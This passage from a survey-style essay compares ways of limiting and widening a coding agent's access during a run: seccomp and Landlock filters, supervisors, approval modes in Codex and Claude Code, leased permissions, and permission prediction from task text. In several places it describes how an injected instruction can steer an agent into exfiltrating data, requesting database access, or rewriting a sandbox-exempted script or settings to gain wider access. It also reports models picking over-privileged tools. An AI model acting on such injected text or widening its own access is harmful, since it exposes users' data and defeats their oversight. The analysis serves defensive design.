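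Rajagopalan and colleagues also found that some of the 2020 filters were too tight. In Bind, the function that the developers had marked as the start of serving eventually returns, and the server then runs clean-up code that calls epoll_ctl. The filter blocked this call, so the server ended abruptly. Two of the 13 additional kernel vulnerabilities depend on calls in the same family, and the serving filters neutralised them on only one server. Part of the measured gain therefore seems to have come from blocking a call the server needed. The original check only sent 100 client requests to each server, so it would not have caught a failure at shutdown.

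Both tools install one filter per phase boundary and never remove it. This causes trouble when a process starts other programs, because they inherit its filter. If program A starts B, and B starts C, then A's filter has to allow

S_A ∪ S_B ∪ S_C

where each S is the set of system calls that one program needs. A therefore holds permissions that only its descendants will use. Coding agents are especially prone to this problem because they usually work through a shell, whose main job is to start other programs.

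Gaidis and colleagues measured this with a collection of shell scripts. The Bash shell needs 84 system calls for its own work, but in a script that compiled software packages, its filter had to allow 176 so that the programs it started would run. SysXCHG, their modification of Linux, removes the excess by storing a filter in each program file. When a process calls execve, the kernel replaces the old program's filter with the new program's. Filters that a developer installs by hand stay in force after the call.

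A process can therefore gain system calls when it switches programs, which departs from pure narrowing. SysXCHG uses digital signatures to stop attackers from writing themselves a generous filter. The kernel refuses to run a protected program if anyone has altered the file or its filter. A program without a stored filter runs without one. The prototype checks signatures only for program files in a chosen group, so the owner of an agent that writes its own programs would have to stop it from running anything outside that group. Exchanging ordinary seccomp filters added at most 2.74 percent to the running time of realistic scripts and up to 7.81 percent to that of very short ones. The owner has to run a modified kernel and sign the programs beforehand.

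Rossi and colleagues built phase-switching filters without changing the kernel by using eBPF, an extended form of the Berkeley Packet Filter that can attach small programs to events inside the kernel. These programs track each thread's phase and return an error for any call that the phase does not allow. A blocked call can therefore become available again when the thread enters a phase that allows it. The experiments measured only speed.

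A very short system call took 309 nanoseconds with this method, 241 under seccomp, and 207 without any filter. The slowest 1 percent of requests also took 2 to 15 percent longer than under seccomp, depending on the web server. Loading the programs requires the Linux capability CAP_BPF, so the method is a poor fit for a developer who wants to restrict an agent on her own computer without root privileges.

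| Work | When the limits change | Can a blocked call return? |
|---|---|---|
| Ghavamnia and colleagues | Once, when serving begins | No |
| Rajagopalan and colleagues | Once for each thread, before its main loop | No |
| Gaidis and colleagues | Whenever a process starts another program in its place | Yes, if the new program's filter allows it |
| Rossi and colleagues | Whenever a thread runs a marked function | Yes, if the new phase allows it |

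Letting a process regain permissions is convenient, but it also weakens security. Rajagopalan and colleagues point out that if a process could re-enable blocked calls, an attacker who took it over could do the same. With filters that depend on marked functions, an attacker who controlled a thread might run the function that leads back to a more permissive phase. Signed filters are harder to abuse, because a process gets the wider permissions only by running a different program. But an attacker may still find a signed program that does what he wants, and a shell is an obvious candidate.

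### Cutting an agent's network after installation

Sandlock applies the idea of phases to agents. Wang and Zheng describe a single script that installs packages and then runs tests. The owner cannot mark the boundary between these phases in the source code beforehand, because the model may have just written the script. But the script has to start the test program with execve, and a supervisor can watch for that call.

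Sandlock divides its rules by when they can be decided. Landlock enforces the rules set before the command starts, such as which directories the command may read or write. A seccomp filter denies some system calls outright and forwards others to the supervisor, which checks conditions that depend on what the command is doing, such as whether a network address is on the permitted list. The supervisor also enforces limits on memory and the number of processes.

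The owner can attach a function, which Wang and Zheng call `policy_fn`, to the supervisor. When the script starts the package installer, the kernel pauses the execve call, the supervisor passes the program's arguments to the function, and the function lets the call continue. The installer then downloads packages from a permitted address. When the script starts the test program, the function empties the list of permitted addresses before it lets the tests begin. The supervisor then refuses any connection the test code tries to open. Before Sandlock reads a program's arguments, it stops any other process that could change them, and it denies the execve call if it can't.

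A process applies Landlock layers and seccomp filters to itself, and no other process can add them to it while it is running. So although Wang and Zheng describe the function as tightening rules that the kernel enforces, a live cut to network access most likely takes effect in the supervisor's own list of addresses. The kernel guarantees that the sandboxed program cannot avoid forwarding its connection attempts to the supervisor, which decides what happens to them.

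If the supervisor crashes, the kernel returns an error for every forwarded call, so the sandboxed program does not regain access. If the supervisor has a bug, or the owner's function does not recognise the test program, the network stays open. The cut is permanent only because the supervisor's software cannot reverse it, whereas the kernel itself prevents a process from removing a Landlock layer. In either case, the rules fixed at the start still set an upper limit on access.

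An owner who wants the kernel to enforce the cut can use a small trusted launcher. It runs the installer, waits for it to finish, applies a further Landlock layer to itself and then starts the tests, which inherit the layer. The launcher has to be trusted because an untrusted script could skip applying the layer. Sandlock has a function that lets a program give up its own file and network access after start-up. In the versions that Sandlock uses, Landlock's network rules cover only TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, so the launcher needs a seccomp filter to block other network traffic.

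Sending traffic through the supervisor adds a delay that is negligible next to a call to a language model. In Wang and Zheng's test, a short message and its reply took 55 microseconds, compared with 20 without a sandbox. More important, although the design is plausible, they have not reported a test in which a running program had network access, lost it and then failed to connect. None of their ten published checks of Sandlock's restrictions covered this case.

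The weakest part is recognising when the phase changes. The owner's function receives the name and arguments of the program that the script is trying to start. Wang and Zheng warn that hostile code can rename or reimplement a tool, so they treat this information as a signal and not as a security boundary. An attacker who has misled the agent can therefore keep network access by never starting anything that looks like a test program. Removing access when the installer exits would be safer, because no later command would have to trigger the removal. The agent's own software usually tracks which command it launched and when that command ended.

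### When the agent goes back to an earlier step

Narrowing suits servers because their work mostly runs in one direction, from setup to serving. Bind may still reload its configuration after months of serving, so SysPart has to leave the calls for this available, but an analysis can find the reloading code because programmers wrote it in advance. An agent that has installed packages and run the tests may discover that one package is missing and need the network again, which could not be seen from its first command.

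The cost can be worked out for any sequence of steps. If Nᵢ is the access that step i needs, then under a narrow-only policy the agent must hold at least

Nᵢ ∪ Nᵢ₊₁ ∪ … ∪ Nₖ

at step i of k, because it can never recover anything it gives up. A fixed list has to cover the needs of all steps throughout. Narrowing saves only the access that no later step will use.

Suppose the developer's agent installs packages, runs the tests, reads the production log, edits the code, installs a missing package and runs the tests again. It needs the network in two of the six steps. A fixed list gives it network access for all six, and perfect narrowing gives it access for the first five. It needs the log only in the third step but must be able to read it from the beginning. It therefore has both permissions for the first three steps, which is enough for a misled agent to read the log and send it away.

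A server has the most access before it accepts its first client, so outsiders have little chance to attack it during start-up. An agent under a narrow-only policy also has the most access at the start, but its first step may be to download packages written by strangers and run their installation scripts. In the example, a malicious package could read the production log during installation, even though the agent doesn't need the log until later. Under weak tranquility in the Bell-LaPadula model, by contrast, a process starts at a low level and rises only when it opens something sensitive.

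An owner can make an agent's run more like a server's by finishing the work that needs broad access before the model starts. Her launch script can download a reviewed set of packages, cut off network access, and then start the commands that the agent chooses. This works well if the packages are known in advance and their installation scripts are harmless. If the agent later needs a package that is missing, it has to do without it or stop.

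The agent's software could instead start the second installation as a new process with the network access the first one had. The kernel would permit this as long as the software had restricted the earlier processes but not itself. Every process would still obey a narrow-only rule, but the session would have regained network access after reading the log. The owner would in effect have widened the agent's access, and she would need a way to decide when that is acceptable.

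## The case for granting more access during a run

Grants that are fixed or can only shrink work poorly for an agent that needs the network twice and a production log once. The owner can instead start the agent with few grants and add others when a step needs them. The argument for this is that the agent holds less access, for less time, than one that received everything at launch.

In the debugging task, a supervisor could approve the access each of the six steps needs and withdraw it when that step ends.

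| Policy | Steps with network access | Steps with log access | Steps with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Narrow-only | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Granted on request and withdrawn after each step | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Granting access during the run helps from the first step, the package installation. The agent has not yet asked for access to the log, so a malicious package cannot read it.

The zero in the table refers only to permissions. The agent still has the text of the log in its context when it installs the missing package in the fifth step.

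Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe how unused access can do harm. In their example, a coding assistant connects to GitHub with a token that covers every repository its user can reach and allows about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. The assistant needs only two read-only tools to summarise one repository's open issues. In an attack they cite, a malicious instruction in a public repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing the contents. A token that could only read the one repository would have prevented this, but the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access.

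They also cite an analysis in which cloud accounts used 1 percent of their permissions, and a study that found that 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. These figures suggest that people write fixed permission lists too broadly, but are weaker evidence for granting access on request, because people can approve requests too broadly as well.

If the owner instead restarts the agent with a longer list of grants each time it lacks something, the agent loses its context, which may include an hour of work that showed it needed the log.

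### A supervisor that opens the file itself

The most cautious way to give a program more access is to leave its limits unchanged and have a supervisor perform one operation that the program cannot, then return the result.

On Linux, a seccomp filter can forward system calls to the supervisor for this purpose. Suppose the agent uses the search program `grep` on the production log:

1. `grep` asks the kernel to open `/var/log/myservice/error.log`. The filter matches the call, and the kernel pauses `grep`.
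2. The kernel sends the supervisor the number of the system call, its raw arguments and the identity of the thread that made it.
3. One argument is a memory address. The supervisor reads the file name at that address and keeps its own copy.
4. The supervisor checks the copy against its policy or asks the developer.
5. If the answer is yes, the supervisor opens the log for reading, and the kernel places a copy of the open descriptor in `grep`. The paused call then returns as if `grep` had opened the file.

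`grep` now has a read-only descriptor for one file. Its filter hasn't changed, so its next request to open a file will also go to the supervisor.

Letting the kernel continue the original call would be unsafe. Another thread in the sandbox could change the file name in memory after the supervisor had checked it, and the kernel would then open a different file. The supervisor avoids this time-of-check to time-of-use race by opening the file itself, using its own copy of the name. It also has to check for symbolic links, which are file names that point to other files. An agent that can write to the source directory could create a link there to a private key, and a supervisor that followed the link would open the key with its own, wider permissions.

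Doing this correctly for every file operation takes a lot of work. Tingmao Wang, a software engineer at Microsoft, considered the method in *Landlock supervise* (2025), a proposal for Landlock. He expected that a supervisor safe from such races would have to handle many file-related system calls itself, which he thought would be extremely complex and would slow programs down.

With Capsicum, FreeBSD's sandbox mechanism, a helper outside the sandbox can pass in an open descriptor in much the same way. It can also pass in a descriptor for a directory, which lets the process open files beneath it. However, a program has to be written to request descriptors from the helper. An unmodified program that tries to open the log gets an error, whereas seccomp can forward its call to the supervisor. That makes seccomp more practical for an agent that runs ordinary command-line tools.

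A supervisor can also perform the whole operation on the agent's behalf, such as searching the log or publishing a code change with a password that never enters the sandbox. The agent then gets less access than any file permission would have given it. But someone has to write each operation in advance, and each one makes the trusted program larger.

### Changing the rules of a running process

Forwarding every call is inefficient if the agent needs a directory with thousands of files. It would be simpler to add the directory to the rules that the kernel already enforces, but a process cannot loosen Landlock rules after applying them. Wang has proposed two ways to change this.

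In the March 2025 proposal, a sandboxing program could attach a supervisor to a Landlock rule set. When the sandboxed process tried to do something outside the rules, the supervisor would receive an event and send back an answer. Wang demonstrated this with a restricted command shell. When the user tried to list the root directory, a prompt offered "yes", "always" and "no", and the user's "yes" allowed the listing. When the user tried to add a line to a system-wide settings file and answered "no", the write failed. The prototype did not yet handle network rules, and Wang had not tested it extensively or measured its speed.

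The intended uses included a protected mode for code editors and terminals, and Firejail, a sandbox for Linux programs, which could prompt for access to an extra file without restarting a program that held a lot of state. Mickaël Salaün, who maintains Landlock, called the idea "very promising" in his reply. Salaün (2025) had earlier wondered whether the supervisor could use fanotify, a Linux interface for reporting file events. After seeing the code, he thought this would mostly add complexity, because fanotify is closely tied to the file system and its access rights do not match Landlock's.

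Making the sandboxed program wait for an answer causes two problems. First, the kernel cannot pause a program at the point where Landlock checks certain operations, such as creating a file. Second, two programs can deadlock, each waiting for the other. Tetsuo Handa, a kernel developer, asked what would happen if the supervisor itself did something that Landlock or another security module blocked.

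Wang (2026) replied on the same mailing list that Landlock's restrictions form a tree. A supervisor normally controls only processes below it, so if Landlock blocks the supervisor, another supervisor higher up has to answer. He wanted to prohibit a process from supervising itself, because self-supervision could cause a deadlock and would provide no security. A loop through another security module would still be possible, though unlikely. Somebody would then have to kill the supervisor, and the kernel would deny the waiting request.

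The February 2026 proposal, Wang (2026), in *Landlock: mutable domains*, gives each supervised layer two sets of rules. The static set S never changes after the process applies it. The supervisor can change the dynamic set D at any time. A layer permits an action if either set permits it, and every layer has to permit it:

A(t) = (S₁ ∪ D₁(t)) ∩ (S₂ ∪ D₂(t)) ∩ … ∩ (Sₙ ∪ Dₙ(t))

An ordinary Landlock layer has no dynamic set, so an owner could set a firm upper limit on access by applying an ordinary layer E first and a supervised layer inside it. The kernel would enforce E as the envelope. Access would then be E ∩ (S ∪ D(t)), which can never include anything outside E, whatever the supervisor approves.

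In this design, the supervisor creates both rule sets and starts a child process. The child gives up its copy of the descriptor that controls the dynamic rules, applies the static rules to itself, and starts the untrusted program. If the program later needs the log directory, the supervisor adds a rule and commits it. The kernel prepares a new copy of the dynamic rules and replaces the old copy with it, so all the changes take effect together.

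Each access check uses only the old rules or only the new ones. Suppose a supervisor moves a permission from `/a` to the subdirectory `/a/b` while the kernel is checking a file in `/a/b`. If the kernel looked at `/a/b` before the change and at `/a` after it, it would find the permission in neither place and wrongly deny access.

Dynamic rules also help with operations that the kernel cannot pause during an access check. The kernel would finish the check, then wait for the supervisor, and allow the request if the supervisor had added a suitable rule. But a Landlock rule applies to a directory and everything beneath it, so a rule added to let the program create one file may also let it create others until the supervisor removes the rule.

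Other developers questioned the details. In Wang's draft, the supervisor removes access by calling `landlock_add_rule` with a special flag. Suess (2026) found this confusing and suggested building a new rule set from the intersection or union of two existing ones. In a second reply, Suess (2026) listed ways a process could accidentally end up supervising itself, for instance if a program applied the rules to all its threads, including the supervisor's own.

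Suess also examined how the supervisor might learn of a denied request. The fanotify modes that can block an operation currently require CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a Linux capability that includes much of root's power, so relying on them would defeat the purpose of a sandbox that ordinary users can set up. Seccomp notifications contain only the raw arguments of a call, so using them would reintroduce the race over file names. He concluded that a new interface made for Landlock was the most practical choice.

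Owners can't use either proposal yet. Wang described the February prototype's code as "largely generated, somewhat buggy, and unreviewed". The work has three stages: a flag for silencing selected denial reports, then dynamic rules, and finally notifications to the supervisor. In the abstract of a talk scheduled for October 8, 2026, Wang (2026) wrote that Linux still had no kernel interface designed for this kind of sandboxing, and that the first of his proposed extensions had been merged for Linux 7.2. That extension is probably the silencing flag, which does not change anyone's access. Meanwhile, he has written a library, libturnstile, that combines seccomp notifications with bind mounts, which make an existing directory appear at another place in the file tree.

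### Running a blocked command again

Coding agents start a new process for each command, so they can avoid changing the limits on a running one. If the sandbox blocks a command, the agent's software can rerun it under wider limits.

By default, OpenAI's Codex can edit files in the project directory but has no network access. *Agent approvals & security* explains that on Linux, Codex starts commands with a seccomp filter and through `bwrap`, a program that restricts each command's view of the file system. On a Mac, Codex passes a profile to macOS's sandboxing program. In both cases, the limits are part of the instruction that launches the command.

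Suppose the model needs to install a missing package. The command requires network access, so Codex asks the user to approve it. If the user approves, Codex runs the command with different limits. According to a comment in Codex's source code, revised in *Clarify sandbox permission override helper semantics (#13703)*, a command can run in the usual sandbox, outside the sandbox, or in the sandbox with extra permissions for that command only. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a tool, `request_permissions`, that lets the model request more permissions while it is working.

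Claude Code also has several ways to widen access. When the sandbox blocks a command, the model can mark it for a retry outside the sandbox. Anthropic's current documentation lists who decides whether the retry runs in an interactive session, which depends on the user's permission mode:

| Permission mode | What happens to a retry outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Manual or acceptEdits | The user sees a prompt |
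| Auto | A separate model reviews the command |
| dontAsk | Claude Code denies it |
| bypassPermissions | It runs without a prompt |

A rule that the user wrote earlier can approve a retry outside the sandbox without a prompt, even in manual mode. For example, if the user has allowed every command that starts with `curl`, a program for transferring data over the network, that rule also covers a retry of `curl` outside the sandbox.

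Claude Code's other ways of granting access keep the command sandboxed. If the user adds a directory to the permitted list, the change applies from the next command, but network access can change while a command is running. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox and that a new web domain triggers a prompt. If the user approves, the proxy can let the connection through without a restart. This is closer to supervised operation, since the proxy makes the connection and the process's own limits stay the same.

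Rerunning a failed process with more access makes the session's grants dynamic, even though each process's grants are fixed. The first process keeps its old limits until it ends, and the kernel enforces the newly approved limits on the second. The agent session continues with the same context, including anything an attacker put there before the request.

Rerunning a blocked command with more access has two practical drawbacks. The first attempt may have done part of its work before the sandbox stopped it, so a script that changes a database could make the same change twice. The approval also covers the whole command. If a build script fails because it cannot write one file and the user approves a retry outside the sandbox, the script can do anything the user's account can do. A supervisor could instead pass the running script a file descriptor, which would give it access to only that file.

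An owner can turn these options off. In strict mode, Claude Code ignores requests to retry a command outside the sandbox. Users can also set Codex to never ask for approval and to work within the limits they chose. Either setting brings the agent closer to fixed grants, although Claude Code can still run commands outside the sandbox if the owner has listed them as exceptions.

### Charging the agent for extra access

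An agent that can ask for more access has no obvious reason to ask for less than it might use. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 language models in 544 scenarios. In more than 30 percent of cases, six of the models chose a tool with more privilege than the task needed. Parkinson and colleagues propose charging the agent for the access it holds, a scheme they call elastic least privilege.

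The agent starts with a baseline, a small set of permissions it can always use without asking. It may request more within the limits its owner has set. A ceiling lists the combinations that nobody may approve. For example, it can forbid an agent from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change outside systems. The agent's past access also counts towards the ceiling.

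A trusted program called the issuer grants each extra permission as a lease. The issuer gives each permission a weight w, which in the example is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administrative changes. A lease lasts at most 60/w minutes, so the agent can hold a read permission for an hour but a write permission for only 20 minutes. The agent can also give a permission back early.

While the agent holds extra permissions, the issuer charges it units from a budget at the rate

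ρ = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₙwₙ) units per minute

The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. It is 1.5 when the session has one of the three dangerous properties and 3 when it has two. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third. The factor h makes repeated requests use more of the budget. It is 1 for the first request and rises if the agent has made others recently. The budget refills over time, and if it runs out, the issuer withdraws all the extra permissions.

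Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an agent that repairs a failing build in a public repository. Its baseline lets it read public issues, which anybody can write, so it already has one dangerous property and s is 1.5. The agent first asks only to read the code, which uses 1.5 units per minute. It finds the fault in six minutes, having used 9 units.

The agent then asks for write access. Writing to a public repository is a way to send data out, so s rises to 3 for both permissions. Because the agent made another request six minutes earlier, h for the new permission is about 1.22. The rate is now

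3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3) ≈ 14 units per minute

The agent makes the repair in another six minutes, using about 84 units, and returns both permissions. In total, it has used 93 units and held write access for 6 minutes. If it had asked for both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have used 240 units, at 12 per minute.

Most of the saving comes from returning the permissions early. An agent that took both at the start but returned them after 12 minutes would have used 144 units. Early return therefore accounts for 96 of the 147 units saved, and the other 51 come from reading the code before asking for write permission.

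The budget would not have stopped the more expensive plan. In the example, it holds 600 units and refills at 5 per minute, so an agent following that plan would still have had 460 units after 20 minutes. The saving therefore depends on the model choosing the cheaper plan, and Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a model has no inherent reason to save its budget. The figures come from a simulation with parameters chosen to show how the scheme works. Nobody has tested the proposal with a real agent, and the main open question is whether models respond to such prices. Parkinson and colleagues suggest comparing agents that see no prices, agents told to prefer lower privilege, agents that see prices but have no enforced budget, and agents with both prices and an enforced budget.

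Some of the protection holds even if an attacker controls the model. Over an hour, an agent with a full budget can use at most 600 + 60 × 5 = 900 units unless its owner adds more. In the example, write access uses at least 9 units per minute, so the agent can have at most 100 minutes of it in that hour, counting each repository separately.

The limit applies only if every route to a resource passes through the issuer. A tool that keeps its own GitHub password bypasses the issuer. The issuer also needs a way to end a lease on time. GitHub can issue tokens that are limited to named repositories and expire after an hour, but a 20-minute lease would need a proxy or a way to cancel tokens early.

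The issuer's records help the owner correct a baseline that is too short or too long. They show which permissions the agent leases in task after task, so the owner can consider adding them to the baseline. They also show which baseline permissions the agent never uses, so the owner can consider removing them. The owner makes both decisions, since a frequent need for a permission is not evidence that permanent access is safe.

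### Automatic narrowing and approved widening

Progent (2025) is a system for controlling what agents may do. According to Parkinson and colleagues, it narrows an agent's policy automatically but expands it only with approval. This follows from the argument for narrow-only grants, since only a request for more access can give an attacker anything new.

The rule is secure only if ordinary software decides whether a request narrows access or adds to it. The software can't rely on the model's description of the request, because an attacker may have written it. If A is the current set of permissions and A′ is the proposed one, the change narrows access only if A′ ⊆ A. This is easy to check for directories, since every directory in the new list must lie within one in the old list. Many requests both add and remove access. If the debugging agent offers to give up network access in exchange for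 the production log, it might become less dangerous overall, but the log is new access, so the request needs approval.

The rule can also lead to more prompts. An agent whose policy narrows after each step has to get approval again when it returns to an earlier step. In the debugging task, it would need approval for the second package installation even though it had network access for the first. Each prompt interrupts the developer, and people tend to approve requests that interrupt them.

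Parkinson and colleagues note in their comparison of systems that Progent does not use prices or leases, so an approved expansion would not expire after a set time.

### When an attacker writes the request

Every way to widen an agent's access is also available to an attacker who has misled the agent. Suppose an outsider sends the crashing service a request containing the sentence "the cause is recorded in the customer database". The service copies the sentence into its log, and the agent reads it and asks for access to the database. The agent's request looks reasonable because it fits the task.

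An attacker may not need to deceive whoever approves requests if the owner has already approved more than they realise. For example, if a rule allows all `curl` commands, a misled model can choose one that sends data to the attacker and retry it outside the sandbox. Anthropic also warns against exempting a script in the project directory from the sandbox, because the agent could rewrite the script and then run it with the user's full access. If an owner turns off the sandbox's file restrictions, a command may be able to edit Claude Code's own settings and widen the access of later commands.

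Defenders of dynamic grants reply that the envelope limits what any request can obtain. If the owner leaves the customer database out of the envelope, the supervisor has to refuse access to it, however convincing the request is. At worst, a misled agent gets every permission in the envelope, but a fixed list of the same permissions would have given it all of them from the start. Granting access on request is therefore no worse than using that list, and it is better whenever a supervisor refuses a request or a lease ends before the attack.

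This reply assumes that the fixed list and the envelope would contain the same permissions, but an owner is likely to make the envelope broader because it has to cover unforeseen needs. In Parkinson and colleagues' example, the envelope lets the agent read and write all 50 of the repositories it works with. An owner who wrote a fixed list for the build repair would include only one repository. A misled agent could then obtain far more through requests than the short list would allow. Dynamic grants are safer than a long fixed list but can be less safe than a short one, so the comparison depends on whether a short list would be enough to finish the task.

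The reply also assumes that an envelope exists. When a user can approve a retry outside the sandbox, the only limit is the permissions of the user's account, which on a developer's computer usually include access to private keys and saved passwords. An owner who wants a smaller envelope can turn off such retries, or run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine so that a retry approved to run outside the sandbox is still confined.

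Leases and budgets help less against theft than against other kinds of misuse, because an agent can read a password and send it away within seconds, long before a 20-minute lease ends. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend that an owner either forbid operations whose harm cannot be undone or require approval for each one. For the crashing service, the developer might allow leases on the source code, require approval for each search of the production log, and leave the customer database out of the envelope.

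## Whether an agent's needs can be known before it starts

A short fixed list of grants is safer than a broad envelope if the agent can finish its task with those grants. Defenders of static and dynamic grants disagree about how often anyone can write such a list before the agent starts.

A grant made before an agent starts is sufficient if it includes all the access the task turns out to need. If something is missing, the agent has to stop, work around the gap or ask for more. Any access the task does not need is excess, which helps only an attacker or an agent that is making a mistake. An owner can always make a grant sufficient by including everything, so the disagreement is about grants that are sufficient and have little excess.

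Most of what a server needs can be known from its code before it starts. Ghavamnia and colleagues could work out which system calls Nginx needs because programmers had already written every operation it performs. An agent's software is also fixed, but part of it runs whatever command the model writes, so the same analysis would show only that the agent may need almost any system call.

Christodorescu and colleagues make a similar comparison with Android apps. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs and a reviewer can check them against the code. An agent has only a request in ordinary language, which often leaves a lot out, so someone has to predict the permissions it needs. The agent's context would help, but it may contain text from an attacker.

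*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) reviews 89 sources and concludes that a system should authorise each action when the agent attempts it, instead of relying on broad trust at the start. This doesn't settle whether grants should be static or dynamic, because a supervisor can check every action against a list that never changes. That choice depends on how well someone can write the list before the agent starts.

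### Predicting permissions from the task text

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether software can write it for office tasks. The design has three parts. A ceiling R lists what the user's department may ever do. A classifier reads the task description and predicts the set of permissions T that it requires. Finally, a few rules based on company policy remove dangerous combinations, F. The agent receives

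G = (R ∩ T) \ F

One rule removes web request rights from any grant that also allows reading the company database. The data department is exempt because its analysts do both.

The dataset contained 600 task descriptions from six departments of a fictional company. A language model had labelled each task with the fewest permissions it required from a list of 15, such as reading email or sending it outside the company. An independent expert's labels agreed almost perfectly with the model's. Noyan used 500 of the tasks for training and the other 100 for testing.

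Noyan compared three classifiers. The simplest used the frequencies of words and word pairs. The second was RoBERTa-large, a small language model that Noyan trained on the 500 tasks. The third was Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic that received six worked examples. Both language models needed higher confidence to grant a risky permission than a harmless one.

| Classifier | Grant was sufficient | Grant was too small | Grant included something unnecessary |
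|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 57% | 43% | 33% |
| RoBERTa-large | 79% | 21% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% | 11% | 42% |

A grant can lack a permission that the task needs and also include one that it doesn't. Because these errors can overlap, the number of tasks with exactly the right grant can only be given as a range, 56 to 77 out of 100 for RoBERTa and 47 to 58 for Haiku.

Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10 percent of grants could be too small, and precision, the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, had to average at least 0.90. No setting met both. At its most permissive setting, Haiku granted too little for 10 percent of tasks, but its precision fell to 0.70. At its strictest setting, RoBERTa reached a precision of 0.94 but granted too little for 27 percent of tasks. The test was also too small to measure failure rates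 precisely, since 11 failures in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 6 to 19 percent.

Noyan's headline result is more favourable. The full system removed 84.4 percent of the risk-weighted access that an agent with all 15 permissions would have had, whereas the department ceilings alone removed 27.9 percent. But the score also rises when the system removes permissions that the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 percent. Adding the ceilings to the classifier raised the score by 0.2 points, all of it from two tasks that lost a permission they needed.

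The combination rules changed nothing when the classifier was working, because its grants never contained a forbidden pair. Noyan also tested the rules without the classifier, as if an attacker had bypassed it. Without it, the rules removed 11.5 to 13.6 percent of the risk-weighted access in three departments but blocked 6 to 31 percent of legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions. Noyan therefore recommends applying the rules during the run, so that an agent loses the second permission only once it has used the first. This would be a form of narrowing, and Noyan has not tested it.

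Many of the remaining errors involved broad permissions. At the recommended setting, a quarter of RoBERTa's unnecessary grants were for reading the database. Noyan argues that a better classifier would not fix this, because one permission covers both harmless and sensitive data, and suggests splitting it by sensitivity. Finer permissions would reduce the excess, but they are harder to predict. It is fairly easy to tell from a request that an agent will need to read files, but harder to tell which directory it will need, and a sandbox grant has to name the directory.

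Noyan lists several other limits. The tasks were all synthetic and legitimate, and the same six departments appeared in training and testing. An attacker who can alter the task description can make the classifier grant too much.

No agent carried out the tasks, which is the most important limit for this disagreement. The labels record what a reader thinks a description implies. A reader who saw "find out why the service is crashing" might list only the source code and the tests. A classifier that predicted the same permissions would count as correct, although an agent with only those permissions could not open the production log. The evaluation therefore shows how well software can reproduce a careful reader's first list, but provides little evidence of how often that list is enough.

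### Policies derived from the user's request

Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian describe in *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), derives more detailed rules. When a request arrives, a policy generator reads it, the documentation for the agent's tools, and context that the developer trusts, and writes a policy for that task. Ordinary software checks every proposed action against the policy. If it refuses an action, it returns a reason, and the agent can try something else or ask the user for confirmation.

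The generator never reads what the agent finds during the work, so a malicious web page cannot influence the policy, but the policy also cannot reflect a production log that the agent discovers halfway through. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also points out that Conseca checks actions one at a time, so a misled agent may be able to cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless.

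*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes PAuth as a replacement for the permissions in OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a user's account with another service. An OAuth permission typically covers a kind of operation, such as sending payments. PAuth would authorise only the operations that the user's task implies, such as one payment to one person.

*Beyond OAuth* considers the objection that ordinary language is too ambiguous to yield precise permissions. It responds in part with an analogy to smart contracts, programs on the Ethereum network that can call one another without holding broad permissions. But a smart contract's code determines which calls it can make, so in this respect it is more like a server than an agent.

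Models also make both kinds of error when they write permission lists themselves. In AuthBench, a test described in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), models had to infer permissions before a run. Even frontier models withheld access the task required and granted access it didn't require, much like Noyan's classifiers.

Other researchers avoid predicting what an agent will need. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), a reviewed file lists the permitted actions and resources for each task, and the model cannot add to it. This is a sound way to test enforcement, but outside an experiment somebody would have to write that file for every new task.

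### Needs that appear during the work

Xiang and colleagues argue that even a policy written for one task can fall short if nobody revises it. In their example of the crashing service, the agent discovers only while working that it needs the production log. They doubt that a policy written at the start could list every log, network address and diagnostic tool the agent might need.

A static grant might have covered this particular need, since services usually keep logs and a developer who knows her service could have included the log directory. But the log might refer to a configuration file on another machine, or to a record in the customer database. To cover every such possibility beforehand, she would have to write the long list she was trying to avoid.

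She could instead write conditions into the plan, for example by allowing access to the log only if the tests pass and the service still crashes. Xiang and colleagues accept that this works for a few expected problems. They object that nobody can list every possible error in advance, and that an attacker who controls part of the environment may be able to choose which condition the agent meets.

Their other examples are easier to handle with fixed grants. In one, a user asks an agent to invite a new colleague to Slack, and the colleague's name and channels are in a message from Bob. The exact permission depends on that message, but its form is clear from the request: the agent may invite the person Bob names and add her to the channels he lists. An owner could approve that rule beforehand and let software fill in the details, as long as an attacker cannot alter the message.

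An agent may plan to fetch last week's sales from one address, then find that the billing service has moved the data to another. It needs a new grant if its existing one covers only the old address, but not if it covers the whole billing service. The narrower the grant, the more likely a small unexpected change will make it insufficient.

Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that revising policies during a run creates a security problem. The agent learns about new needs from logs, error messages and web pages, so outside data begins to influence what it is permitted to do. They consider distinguishing harmless policy changes from malicious ones to be the central research problem. They argue that Progent is exposed to the security problem because the model that revises its policies reads the outside text directly.

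Existing tests provide little evidence of how often a policy has to change. Xiang and colleagues report that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used test of attacks on agents, require a new plan or policy. They attribute this to the test, which they think lacks the complicated tasks that real users set. A defender of static grants could instead take it as evidence that most needs are predictable.

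### Agents that take more access than they need

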